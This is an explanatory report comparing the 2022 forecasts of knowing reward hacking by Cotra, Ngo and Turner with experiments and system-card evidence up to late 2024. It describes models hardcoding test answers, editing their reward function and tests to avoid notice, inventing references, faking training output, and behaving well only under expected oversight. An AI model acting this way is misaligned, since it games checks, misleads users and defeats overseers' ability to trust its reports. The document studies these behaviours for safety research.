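# Situationally aware reward hacking: its timing and its trend with capability, compared with the 2022 forecasts

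## Reward hacking and models that know they are being graded

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured, against the designer's intention. The name comes from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains AI systems by making behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward, but researchers also use it for the same behaviour in tests, where no reward is at stake. It happens because people who train and test AI systems can rarely measure what they care about, so they measure something close to it. In typical examples from *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) stands in for working code. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares reward hacking to a student who copies the homework answers and gets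 the marks without learning the material.

In 2022 several researchers predicted that AI models would start to reward hack knowingly as they became more capable, and that the problem would get worse and harder to see. From 2024, developers and outside testers reported language models that wrote out a plan to exploit a grader and then carried it out.

### The boat and the claw

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment such as a game or a simulator. At each step, the agent receives an observation and takes an action. A reward function assigns the result a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. In the 2010s, agents usually started with no prior knowledge. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), which announced a platform for training agents on ordinary computer games, describes agents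 that "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials" and learn to repeat whatever happened to earn reward. During training, only the reward separates good behaviour from bad. If the reward function ranks an unwanted behaviour above the one the designer intended, the reward is misspecified, and training will favour the unwanted behaviour once the agent stumbles on it.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of reward hacking, an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared.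 It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players. Krakovna and colleagues class the targets as a shaping reward, meaning points along the way that make a task easier to learn. The algorithm worked correctly, but these points changed which behaviour earned the most reward, so the designers had given it the wrong thing to maximise.

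The boat-racing agent could not have known that it was cheating. To cheat knowingly, an agent needs some idea of what its designers wanted and how that differs from the score. This agent received screen pixels, sent key presses, and was rewarded with a score that separate software read off the screen. Nothing it received indicated that the designers wanted it to finish the race. It had no experience of similar games, but one remedy OpenAI proposed was to train on many of them, so that a system might infer from them that the goal of a race is to finish.

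An obvious fix is to let people judge the behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for this. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If its predicted rewards add up to *a* over the first clip and *b* over the second, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is $e^a/(e^a+e^b)$, which is about 73 percent when *a* is one point higher than *b*. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to maximise the predicted reward, while the person continues to compare new clips.

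Training on human preferences taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its manipulator between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

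OpenAI wrote that such agents "trick the evaluators", which fairly describes the effect, but the process involved no identifiable trickery. Some of the robot's movements happened to look like grasping from the camera's position, people preferred those clips, and training made such movements more common. According to the appendix to the 2017 paper, the researchers had removed other hints about the task from their experiments, so that human feedback was the agent's "only guidance about what it ought to do". The agent received that feedback as a number, which included no information about who produced it or the angle they were looking from.

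So reward hacking can occur, and increase, without any understanding by the agent. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, leaving the poorer one closer to the intended behaviour. Finding that reward hacking increases with capability would therefore not be enough to confirm the 2022 forecasts, which concerned exploits that the model understands.

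### What changes when the model knows

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including text about rules, software testing and the training of AI models, so they can have the knowledge that the boat agent lacked. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) used the term situational awareness for a model's ability to reason about its own training process and the context in which it is used. More generally, it is the ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being trained, tested or watched, when choosing actions. Ngo found a modest early sign of this in GPT-3, a language model from 2020. When asked how to answer a question about the Moon landing if the reviewer scoring the answer was a conspiracy theorist, GPT-3 chose the reply that nobody had landed there.

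A small invented example shows what such knowledge changes. A developer wants a function that gives the postage for a parcel of any weight: 3 euros, plus 2 euros per kilogram. The developer checks it with three tests, for parcels of 1, 2 and 10 kilograms. A model submits this:

```python
def postage(kg):
    return {1: 5, 2: 7, 10: 23}[kg]
```

The code is a table of the three expected answers. It passes every test and fails on a parcel of 4 kilograms.

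Suppose the model doesn't recognize that the tests stand for a broader goal. Tables like this one scored well in its training, and it treats the task as making three lines come out right. It is then in the same position as the boat agent. Now suppose the model produces identical code and gets the same score, but first writes that the developer clearly wants postage for every weight, that the checker tries only three weights, and that a table will pass.

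The difference appears when conditions change. If the developer adds a sentence saying that the function must handle all weights, the ignorant model has new information and may well write the formula. The knowing model already had that information. It could also disguise the table as arithmetic so that a reviewer misses it, or write honest code whenever it expects a person to read the result. But it can also use what it knows to tell the developer that the tests are thin. Situational awareness makes knowing exploitation possible, but whether a model exploits anything depends on the inclinations it acquired in training.

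A *knowing exploit* is a reward hack for which there is evidence that the model recognised it as unintended. The definition relies on evidence because nobody can observe a model's knowledge directly. Much of that evidence comes from the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a task. The chain of thought may not reflect what drives the model's behaviour, and a model that writes nothing about cheating may still have recognised that the exploit was unintended. In the 2022 forecasts, situationally aware reward hacking had a narrower meaning, in which a model behaves as intended most of the time and exploits flaws only where it predicts that nobody will notice.

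Current models have some of the knowledge that situationally aware reward hacking requires. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. The main measure, AUROC, is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models. Because the models were asked to spot tests, the results don't show how often they consider the question unprompted or act on their conclusion.

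### From human ratings to automatic checks

Most forecasters in 2022 had in mind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which chatbot developers used and in which the reward comes from a model of human judgements. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagined one powerful network learning software development, novel-writing and much else through "human feedback on diverse tasks". Ngo assumed a mixture of human feedback and automated evaluations, which was closer to later practice. When the reward depends on a person's opinion, exploiting it mostly means misleading that person, and Ngo worried that models would learn to give plausible-sounding answers instead of true ones.

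Most of the evidence, however, comes from reasoning models, which are language models that developers train with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before they act or answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which solved 74 percent of the problems on a demanding American school mathematics exam, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier chatbot model. OpenAI gave few details of the rewards it used to train o1, but *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its own reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1.

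To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers to each question. A program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, and ran code submitted for a programming problem against a fixed set of test cases. Layout also counted towards the reward, but nobody graded the reasoning itself. The algorithm then subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. Training made answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

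Suppose 4 of 16 programs pass their tests, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0. Each passing program then gets a normalized score of about +1.7, and each failing one about −0.6. If one of the four passed by using a table like the one in the postage function, it also gets +1.7, and training strengthens whatever produced it as much as it strengthens the honest solutions.

This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as unit tests or a known answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the change happened because a program can check the outcome of many reasoning tasks without consulting human preferences. The method was also very effective. R1-Zero's score on the same mathematics exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. By March 2026, *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) described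 it as the dominant method for this stage of a reasoning model's training.

Developers adopted automatic checks partly to avoid reward hacking. Guo and colleagues didn't use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large training runs. They did use human preferences to train R1 for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final phase's 1,700 steps, because they had found that more steps with those preferences could lead to hacking.

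An automatic check leaves little to exploit when a problem has a single correct number as its answer. Code is easier to exploit because tests try a program on only a few of its many possible inputs. An agent that can run commands and edit files may also be able to access the tests, and Rogero describes current agents both writing answers to match the tests and tampering with the tests directly. The 2022 forecasts were largely about models that mislead people, while much of the evidence is about models that get past automated checks. Models can exploit these checks just as knowingly, but such exploits are weaker evidence for the part of the forecasts about deceiving a human supervisor.

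### Why it mattered, and what there is to judge

The main worry was about models' goals rather than inflated scores. Ngo argued that once models understood their own training, goals that conflicted with human wishes would earn the most reward and training would reinforce them. A later version of the paper lists knowing reward hacking as one route to this, because it could strengthen a habit of reasoning about how to influence the feedback. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a relevant experiment. Rogero writes that learning to hack coding tasks made models far more prone to other misbehaviour, including deception and the sabotage of safety research, and that RLHF then removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

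One of three questions in judging the 2022 forecasts is whether models began knowingly exploiting their rewards when the forecasters expected. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, was reporting reward hacking in leading models by mid-2025. Whether that was early or late depends on the dates the forecasts implied and on what counts as a case of knowing exploitation.

Another question is whether the rate rose with capability. A common measure of capability is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes half the time. Rogero compared several benchmarks in September 2026 and found mixed results.

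The last question is whether the reported rates are believable. A hacking rate is the share of runs in which a detector finds hacking, and readers can't interpret it unless the publisher describes the runs, the tasks and the detector. The detector is often a monitor, a language model that reads another model's transcripts and flags suspicious ones. The rate also depends heavily on the harness, the software around the model in a test, which sets its tools, permissions, prompts and scoring. If a developer reports that hacking fell from 30 percent in one model to 10 percent in the next, the newer model may cheat less, the harness may have had fewer exploitable flaws, or the monitor may have missed more hacking. If the newer model can tell a test from real work, it may also have behaved well because it recognised the test.

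## What the 2022 forecasts committed to

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published one of the two main forecasts in July 2022. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, published the other in August. Both explained how training could lead a capable model to knowingly exploit its rewards. Neither forecast gave a date for the first case or predicted a hacking rate, so testing them against later results requires working out what their arguments imply.

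### Ngo: from accidental hacks to chosen ones

Ngo imagined developers training one network to predict large amounts of data, then using reinforcement learning to train it to do a wide range of tasks on a computer. Training would continue until the network matched or exceeded people on most of those tasks, which Ngo would call artificial general intelligence (AGI). He split the process into three phases with no sharp boundaries, and the argument about reward hacking is in the first two.

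In the first phase, developers try to reward what they want, but some rewards are misspecified, and the network learns the goals those rewards reinforce. A model trained to produce scientific findings might come to value compelling results and falsify its data. Ngo worried more about goals that are rewarded across many tasks, because a model is more likely to keep pursuing them in new situations. These include honesty and obedience, but also looking productive and making money. He expected the honest and obedient goals to dominate during this phase, since the model could not yet manage complex deception and people would gradually notice and penalise the exceptions.

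In the second phase the model becomes situationally aware, which Ngo expected because awareness helps with ordinary work. A model needs information about which steps it can carry out to plan a task, and information about how AI systems usually go wrong helps it check its own answers. But a model that can apply such facts to itself can also apply facts about the reward its supervisor will give or the test suites that people use to evaluate it. Ngo predicted that models would build these facts into "plans in ways that humans wouldn't endorse".

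Awareness then changes which goals training reinforces. Wherever the reward is wrong, a model that sincerely tries to do what people want gets less reward than a model that aims at the reward itself. Suppose the developer of the postage function from the previous section mistypes the third test, so that it expects 25 euros for the 10-kilogram parcel instead of 23. The honest formula fails that test, but a table copied from the tests passes all three, so training favours the table. If the tests were correct, both programs would pass and training would favour neither. The pressure that Ngo described comes from cases in which honesty reduces reward.

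The last step concerns how a reward-seeking model would behave. Ngo thought an obvious strategy was to obey people in general and disobey them only where "disobedience is hard for humans to notice" and the reward is higher. Cotra had described almost the same policy a month earlier, in which the model keeps up an appearance of honesty and cheats whenever "it is possible to evade detection" and cheating would benefit it.

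In the strict sense, situationally aware reward hacking requires a model to predict what its supervisors will catch, and that prediction must influence when it cheats. A model that says in its chain of thought that it will cheat, and then openly overwrites a test file, has committed a knowing exploit. It meets the strict definition only if there is also evidence that it expected to get away with it and would not have cheated otherwise.

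Ngo expected selective misbehaviour to develop gradually out of the accidental kind and to be much harder to catch. He thought that finding clever ways to solve a hard task takes the same reasoning skills as finding clever ways to make people believe it is solved, so developers who train for one would also get the other.

The passages quoted here date from August 2022, when Ngo was the sole author, and read the same in the forum post and the first version of the paper. The paper has since changed a good deal. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Ngo about it, mentions a revision from December 2022. Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann became co-authors during the revisions. The current text is a useful statement of the argument, but it includes evidence published as late as early 2025, so its examples can't serve as predictions. The August text already describes the strict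 behaviour, although the name "situationally-aware reward hacking" first appeared in the revisions.

### Cotra: the training game

Cotra imagined a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do everything a human scientist could do at a desk with a computer. The story rests on three assumptions. First, Magma races to build the most powerful model it can. Second, reinforcement learning on human feedback and other measures of performance, applied to harder and more varied tasks, is enough to produce such a model. Third, Magma makes only a "naive" safety effort, meaning it tests for bad behaviour and trains away whatever it finds. Cotra adopted the first and third assumptions to simplify the discussion, not because she believed them, and she thought the story was very unlikely to happen exactly as described.

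Alex would understand its training about as well as Magma's engineers do. Cotra placed Alex on a spectrum of situational awareness. GPT-3 had little, since it could recite facts about language models but rarely use them. Dogs have more, since they seem to understand that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking, and schoolchildren have more than dogs. Alex would have even more, like a literature student who knows how a professor's politics affect grades.

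A model with this understanding would learn to play what Cotra calls the training game. It would make its behaviour look as good as possible to the people in charge while knowingly disregarding their intent whenever that earned more reward. Evaluators' mistakes create the incentive to do this. Cotra wrote that if the medieval Catholic Church had trained Alex, Alex would have earned more reward by lying about the solar system than by reporting what it knew. Today's evaluators presumably have blind spots too, and they also respond to flattery and overlook slow or diffuse harms.

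Cotra argued that the obvious remedies would change how Alex played the training game but wouldn't stop it from playing. More thoughtful evaluators would still be people Alex could manipulate. If Magma set traps by staging opportunities to cheat and punishing Alex for taking them, Alex would estimate how likely each opportunity was to be a trap. It might conclude that an opportunity was genuine if exploiting it required a software flaw that no human knew about, since nobody could have staged that. Honesty would at best earn as much reward as playing the training game, and only if training contained no case in which Alex could see that deception would earn more.

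Cotra's story focused on misleading human judges, which does not match well with the later evidence from automatic checks. In an appendix, she called attacks on the reward machinery, such as editing logs or altering recorded scores, "more speculative". Alex would know that people would regard such acts as blatant violations and punish them heavily if they found out. Cotra explained in a footnote that she focused on human feedback because many researchers already agreed that fully automated rewards were risky but were mostly optimistic about human feedback.

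Cotra put no probability on the training game and no date on its first appearance, though she wrote that the models of 2022 lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play it. She gave numbers only for other events. She thought transformative AI, meaning AI that causes an explosion in science and technology, was plausible within 15 to 30 years, and put the chance of it arriving within ten years at more than 5 percent. If all three of her assumptions held, she considered an AI takeover more likely than not, though she wasn't confident even of that.

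### What experiments had found about capability

Cotra and Ngo argued mostly from theory. The most direct experimental evidence available to them came from Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt, who published *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* in January 2022. They built four environments with flawed rewards: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar management and an Atari game. In each, they could compute both the proxy reward used in training and a true reward that represented the designer's aim. They varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the network, the length of training, the precision of actions and the quality of observations.

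More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars near a motorway junction. The aim was to shorten journeys, but the proxy reward measured average speed. Smaller networks let cars merge reasonably, but larger ones learned to hold back the merging traffic, which kept the average speed on the motorway high while the merging cars waited. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively past a certain level of capability and the true reward dropped sharply, so a developer who had tested only smaller networks would have had no warning.

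Ngo cited this work as a reason to expect larger-scale misbehaviour from more capable systems. It supports that expectation, but the agents, like the boat-racing agent, did not know what people wanted, which in this case was shorter journeys. The experiments therefore could not show whether more capable models would be more willing to exploit a flaw they recognised.

In October 2022, after both forecasts, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton reported a result that points the other way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used language models and learned rewards, which is closer to what Cotra and Ngo had in mind. Collecting fresh human judgements throughout training would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against the proxies. Both scores rose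 at first, but with more optimisation the gold score peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

They found a simple formula for this. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, which measures how far training has shifted the model's outputs. Under reinforcement learning, the change in the gold score roughly followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

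where *α* governs the early gains and *β* the later losses. The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and beyond that point further training makes the answers worse by the standard that matters.

The comparison relevant to the forecasts was between language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gap between the two scores and the location of the peak were about the same for both models, although the larger one started from a better position and gained less from the training. If capability by itself made over-optimisation worse, the larger model should have had a wider gap or reached its peak after a smaller shift.

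This is real but narrow counter-evidence. The researchers compared only two model sizes, and the models wrote single answers, with no tests to edit or files to search. The experiment also did not measure whether a model recognised that it was exploiting anything. The two results are also compatible. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, more capable agents found strategies that weaker ones missed. Gao and colleagues' models may have had no such strategies to discover, in which case the amount of optimisation would matter more than the size of the model being optimised.

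### Turner: reward as a cause, not a goal

Alex Turner, who had written a doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning, disputed the premise that capable models would aim at reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), published in the same month as Cotra's essay, he defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He argued that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal".

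Turner's reason was that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these need not be about reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot when it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot is tidying up, its network is presumably processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to tidy. The robot may later learn that the button causes reward, but Turner saw no reason why it would then want to press the button, because training had never strengthened a desire for reward.

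Turner disputed the argument that training, because it selects for high reward, should eventually produce agents that pursue reward. He argued that training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only when the rubbish reaches the bin, selecting for reward also selects for binning rubbish. He added that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness without producing people who care mainly about it.

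Cotra had considered a similar objection and rejected it. She argued that someone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to know a particular way in which training fails to find the highest-scoring strategy. She said she would change her mind if researchers repeatedly predicted such failures in advance and were right. She and Turner disagree largely about cases in which doing the task and earning the reward require different behaviour. In Turner's examples the same behaviour mostly achieves both, whereas Cotra thought human error would create exceptions often enough for training to favour a model that watches for them.

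If Turner was right, reinforcement learning does not by default produce a model that seizes control of its own reward, but his argument doesn't rule out models that knowingly exploit their tests. A model that submits a table in place of a postage function may have acquired the goal of passing tests, because passing tests preceded reward in its training. It could pursue that goal knowing that the developer wanted something else. By Turner's definition, it would be a reward optimizer only if it would also choose a higher recorded score over passing the tests. Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, later interpreted OpenAI's results on reasoning models this way. He said the models optimised for passing the tests, which he distinguished from optimising for reward.

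His argument also had a large gap, which he acknowledged. He had "not yet tried to analyze" what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Because of its pretraining text, such a model can have thoughts about rewards and graders from the first step of reinforcement learning, which can then strengthen them. Almost all of the later evidence comes from such models.

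### Five claims to test

The five claims below divide these authors' arguments into parts that evidence could support or undermine separately. None of the authors listed predictions, and some of the claims go beyond what they wrote.

Cotra's and Ngo's forecasts are also both limited to training, where exploits earn reward and so become more common. Many later results come from tests in which a model cheats on a task described in its instructions and receives no reward. *confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) calls the first behavior misspecified-reward exploitation and the second task gaming, and points out that one can occur without the other. Cheating in a test is therefore evidence for the forecasts only if we assume the model learned to cheat in training.

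Cotra and Ngo both held Claim 1, that knowing exploits will appear. Cotra wrote that "Alex will knowingly violate human intent in order to increase reward", and the key claim of Ngo's second phase was that models able to reason about their training would learn to pursue misaligned goals deceptively. Neither gave a date or a number, and Ngo said nobody knew how far away models were from intentionally deceiving careful human supervisors. Both predicted the strict, selective kind of hacking, which goes further than a plain knowing exploit. Counting a plain knowing exploit as a success for them is a later reader's decision, though a reasonable one, since a model can't exploit flaws selectively without recognising them.

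Claim 2, that situationally aware reward hacking will appear as models near general capability, is mostly an inference from the settings the forecasters chose. Cotra's hypothetical model, Alex, could automate scientific research, and Ngo placed deceptive behaviour in the phase just before the one in which models clearly qualify as AGI. Cotra came closest to stating the claim directly. She expected AI systems to respond to incentives more strategically once their awareness and planning resembled those of smart humans instead of small animals. Her dates for transformative AI give a rough timetable for this kind of reward hacking only if a reader assumes that the two arrive together. Neither author wrote that weaker models would not exploit rewards knowingly, so an early case wouldn't refute either argument, though it would count against treating near-human capability as a precondition.

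Neither Ngo nor Cotra wrote the third claim, that the rate of situationally aware reward hacking will rise with capability. Ngo predicted that deception would become harder for unaided humans to catch as models became more intelligent, which is a claim about detection. He also expected models to value obedience and honesty less over time, which implies a growing inclination to cheat but not any particular rate. Cotra wrote that the danger of a model playing the training game and eventually attempting a takeover "gets worse rather than better as models scale up". But she expected penalties to dramatically reduce the bad behaviour that researchers could detect.

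The claim's best support in 2022 came from Pan and colleagues' experiments, but the agents in them knew nothing about their designers. Gao and colleagues' comparison of model sizes counts somewhat against the claim. Extending those experiments to predict a rising rate of knowing exploits in language models is a later reader's inference. The claim is still worth testing because a steady rise would be bad news regardless of who predicted it, but a flat or falling rate would not show that Ngo or Cotra was wrong.

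The fourth claim, that misbehaviour will go from crude to subtle, is mainly Ngo's. He expected people to notice and penalise simple misbehaviour in the first phase, and later misbehaviour to evolve from it and become much harder to catch. His examples of more careful strategies include emotionally manipulating supervisors and hiding money for later use. He gave no timetable and didn't claim that the change could be traced neatly from one model release to the next. In Cotra's story, by contrast, Alex manipulates people gently while they are in control and acts openly only once it can win. She allowed that Magma might catch a premature, clumsy attempt along the way, but didn't assume it would.

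Claim 5 is that *penalties will partly teach concealment*, and Cotra and Ngo both held it firmly. Cotra expected that punishing Alex for a failed attempt to seize control would make it "more patient and calculating". More generally, she thought it would learn to avoid only the bad acts that people might discover and punish later. Ngo wrote that if models began to manipulate people in earnest, nobody knew how to train them to stop "as opposed to just doing it more carefully". The word "partly" reflects Cotra's view that the same methods would get rid of most everyday safety problems, such as prejudiced speech or the accidental deletion of a company's code. Neither author estimated how much of an apparent improvement would be concealment.

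The changes described in claims 3 and 5 would move a published hacking rate in opposite directions. If one model cheats in 10 percent of runs and a monitor catches 80 percent of those cases, the developer reports a rate of 8 percent. If its successor cheats in 20 percent of runs but the monitor catches only 30 percent of them, the developer reports 6 percent, and hacking appears to have fallen although it has doubled. Ngo warned that if people observed less deception as training went on, they would not be able to tell whether the model had become more obedient or more careful. Cotra expected optimists and pessimists to go on citing the same observations for years, because researchers who stopped finding bad behaviour would see the same thing whether the model had improved or had learned to anticipate their tests.

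## Dating the first knowing exploits

The date of the first knowing exploit depends on what counts as evidence that a model knew it was exploiting something. If any reasoning about a grader is enough, the date could be May 2024. If the model must cheat only where it expects to go undetected, there was no clear case by mid-2025.

### Four grades of evidence

The postage function, which passed its three tests using a table of their answers, can illustrate four grades of evidence. In a *silent* exploit, the model submits the table and gives no sign of recognising anything wrong. In an *admitted* exploit, it says afterwards, when asked, that the developer would not have wanted the table. In a *stated* exploit, it mentions how the checker works, or calls the table a hack, in its reasoning before it submits. In a *selective* exploit, it submits the table when it expects only the tests to run, and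 the actual postage formula when it expects a person to read the code.

When a model's reasoning doesn't mention an exploit, the model may still have known about it, because models can learn to keep incriminating remarks out of their reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learned to do this when it was penalised for such remarks, and kept cheating.

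An admission shows that the model can recognise the act as unintended once someone draws attention to it, but not that it recognised this while acting. When asked about its earlier work, a model rereads the transcript and judges it, much as a different model could, and it may lean towards agreeing with a question that sounds like an accusation. Denials are even less informative. The December 2024 system card for the reasoning model o1 (OpenAI, 2024) describes interviews in which Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, confronted o1 about things it had done against the wishes of its developers or users. In 99 percent of cases, o1 denied the act or made up a false explanation.

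Reasoning written before the act is better evidence, depending on its content. If a model notes that the checker runs three tests, it knows how its work will be scored, but an honest programmer may need to know that too. The reasoning shows that the model recognised the exploit as unintended only if it includes a remark that the developer wanted something else or that the table is a cheat. The word "hack" alone is ambiguous, since programmers use it for any crude fix.

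The strict 2022 definition requires selective exploitation. To test for it, researchers would give a model the same opportunity to cheat under conditions that differ only in the risk of detection, and compare how often it cheats. This test measures behavior, so it doesn't rely on the model to report its conduct honestly. The results can still mislead, because a warning about detection may also change how the model understands the task. A model that predicted detection perfectly would never cheat where researchers could see it, so failing to find selective exploits is only weak evidence that there are none.

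### Experiments that trained models to cheat

In May 2024, Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to exploit flaws in some tasks will also exploit flaws in tasks it has never seen (*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*). They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that predates reasoning models, and first taught it to write in a scratchpad before answering. They told the model that nobody would see the scratchpad, and they ignored it when scoring.

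The researchers built four sets of multiple-choice training tasks on which the highest-scoring answer was often a bad one, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five answers to every prompt, and the researchers trained it on the highest-scoring one. They then tested it on four other sets of tasks, where its hacking rate had risen 2.6-fold on average. The increases ranged from 1 to 19 percentage points.

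The largest increase came on a task much like the postage example with the mistyped test. The model had to choose between a correct program, which failed the one faulty test, and a program that only listed the expected answers. In one sample, the trained model wrote in its scratchpad that the choice should depend only on passing the tests, and it picked the second program. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo label samples of the model's reasoning from before and after training. After training, it more often considered how its answer would be evaluated and what the user or grader believed.

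These are stated exploits only in the sense that the model's reasoning mentions the grader. Nothing in the published samples shows that the model thought its answer was unintended. The prompt for the programming task said that the tests alone would decide, so the model may have believed it was following instructions. In another task, the model, acting as an email assistant, told its user to ignore a complaint about the assistant itself. It wrote in its scratchpad only that the message was not critical, and didn't mention avoiding blame. At least half of the prompts in the experiments rewarded a bad answer, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that real training contains far fewer such prompts.

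A month later, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which they trained "helpful-only" Claude models, which had no training to refuse harmful requests, on a series of increasingly serious gameable tasks. According to the summary in *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), training on such tasks can lead models to alter a checklist to appear more successful, and even to edit their own reward function. In a few runs, the model also changed the tests so that people would not notice the edit, and in a published sample of its hidden reasoning, it states this purpose in advance.

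That is a stated exploit with recognition, and it meets part of the strict definition because the model anticipated that people might detect what it did. It doesn't show that the risk of detection determined whether the model cheated. The researchers had also arranged the tasks so that each would prepare the model for a worse one. The experiment therefore shows that training could produce this behavior by that date, but not that any developer's ordinary training had done so.

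*Honesty to Subterfuge* dropped the special training and tested ordinary models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, the early version of o1. Each model attempted a task, reflected on the result and tried again within the same conversation. This led some of them to game the tasks, although the set-up still gave them repeated feedback about their scores.

### o1-preview and o1 in late 2024

In the first o1 system card, released with o1-preview in September 2024, OpenAI (2024) reported that better reasoning had made reward hacking more frequent in its security tests. In these tests, a model must break into deliberately vulnerable software and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In one test, a bug stopped the target software from starting. The model found a misconfigured control interface on the machine running the test and used it to launch a new copy of the target with a command that printed the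 hidden text.

This well-known example is a silent exploit, because OpenAI listed the model's steps without quoting any reasoning about whether the route was allowed. The task, breaking into a computer system, had become impossible to complete as designed, so the model could reasonably have regarded any way in as legitimate. OpenAI called the behaviour benign and compared it to ordinary troubleshooting. o1-preview and its smaller sibling solved few of the harder challenges, and OpenAI noted that most of their solutions were shortcuts that the contest organisers hadn't foreseen, which this kind of contest allows. Three months later, OpenAI wrote that it had not seen such hacking from the finished o1 on its security tasks.

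Another result in the September system card is closer to what Cotra and Ngo had predicted. OpenAI ran a monitor over about 100,000 of o1-preview's responses to artificial user requests. In 0.38 percent of them, the model gave a false answer and its chain of thought contained some evidence that it knew the answer was false. In one example, a user who had received a brownie recipe asked for more references. The model wrote in its chain of thought that it couldn't retrieve real web addresses and should therefore write plausible ones. It then gave the user a list of pages that did not exist.

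Here the model's reasoning recognised the falsehood beforehand, and the answer misled a user. OpenAI suggested that deception of this kind could come from reward hacking during RLHF, if training had put too much weight on satisfying users. If that explanation is right, the first stated exploit in a released model dates from September 2024. But nobody showed that inventing references had earned o1-preview a higher reward, and the quoted reasoning doesn't mention a grader.

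METR's tests in late 2024 produced a case that is easier to classify as reward hacking. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025), a survey of such cases, describes a task in which o1-preview had to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further), without changing the script's behaviour. After several failed attempts, o1-preview made the script copy a finished reference model and add random noise to it to "simulate" the training.

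METR's scoring accepted any model close enough to the reference, so an exact copy would have passed. The noise that o1-preview added to its copy could not improve the score, but it made the copy look more like the product of real training. This suggests that o1-preview knew what an honest result would look like and was imitating one. It does not prove an intention to deceive, because o1-preview may have misunderstood the scoring and thought the noise was necessary.

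Apollo's tests of the same models came closest to showing selective behaviour. Apollo gave o1-preview a goal and let it discover in a file that its developers wanted something else. Depending on the version of the scenario, the model read either that it would be deployed only if it complied with the developers' wishes or that it was already deployed with little oversight. OpenAI quotes o1-preview explaining that it would choose the developers' preferred strategy during testing so it could work towards its own goal later. OpenAI reported that the finished o1 switched in this way in 37 percent of scenarios.

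So by September 2024 a model could adjust its behaviour to how much oversight it expected, and explain why. This was not reward hacking, because Apollo had supplied the goal and strongly encouraged o1-preview to pursue it, and the model did not exploit a flaw in any score. The results show that a model had the ability needed for the strict form of the behaviour forecast in 2022, but not that training had given a model the inclination to use it for reward.

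### Chess and special cases in early 2025

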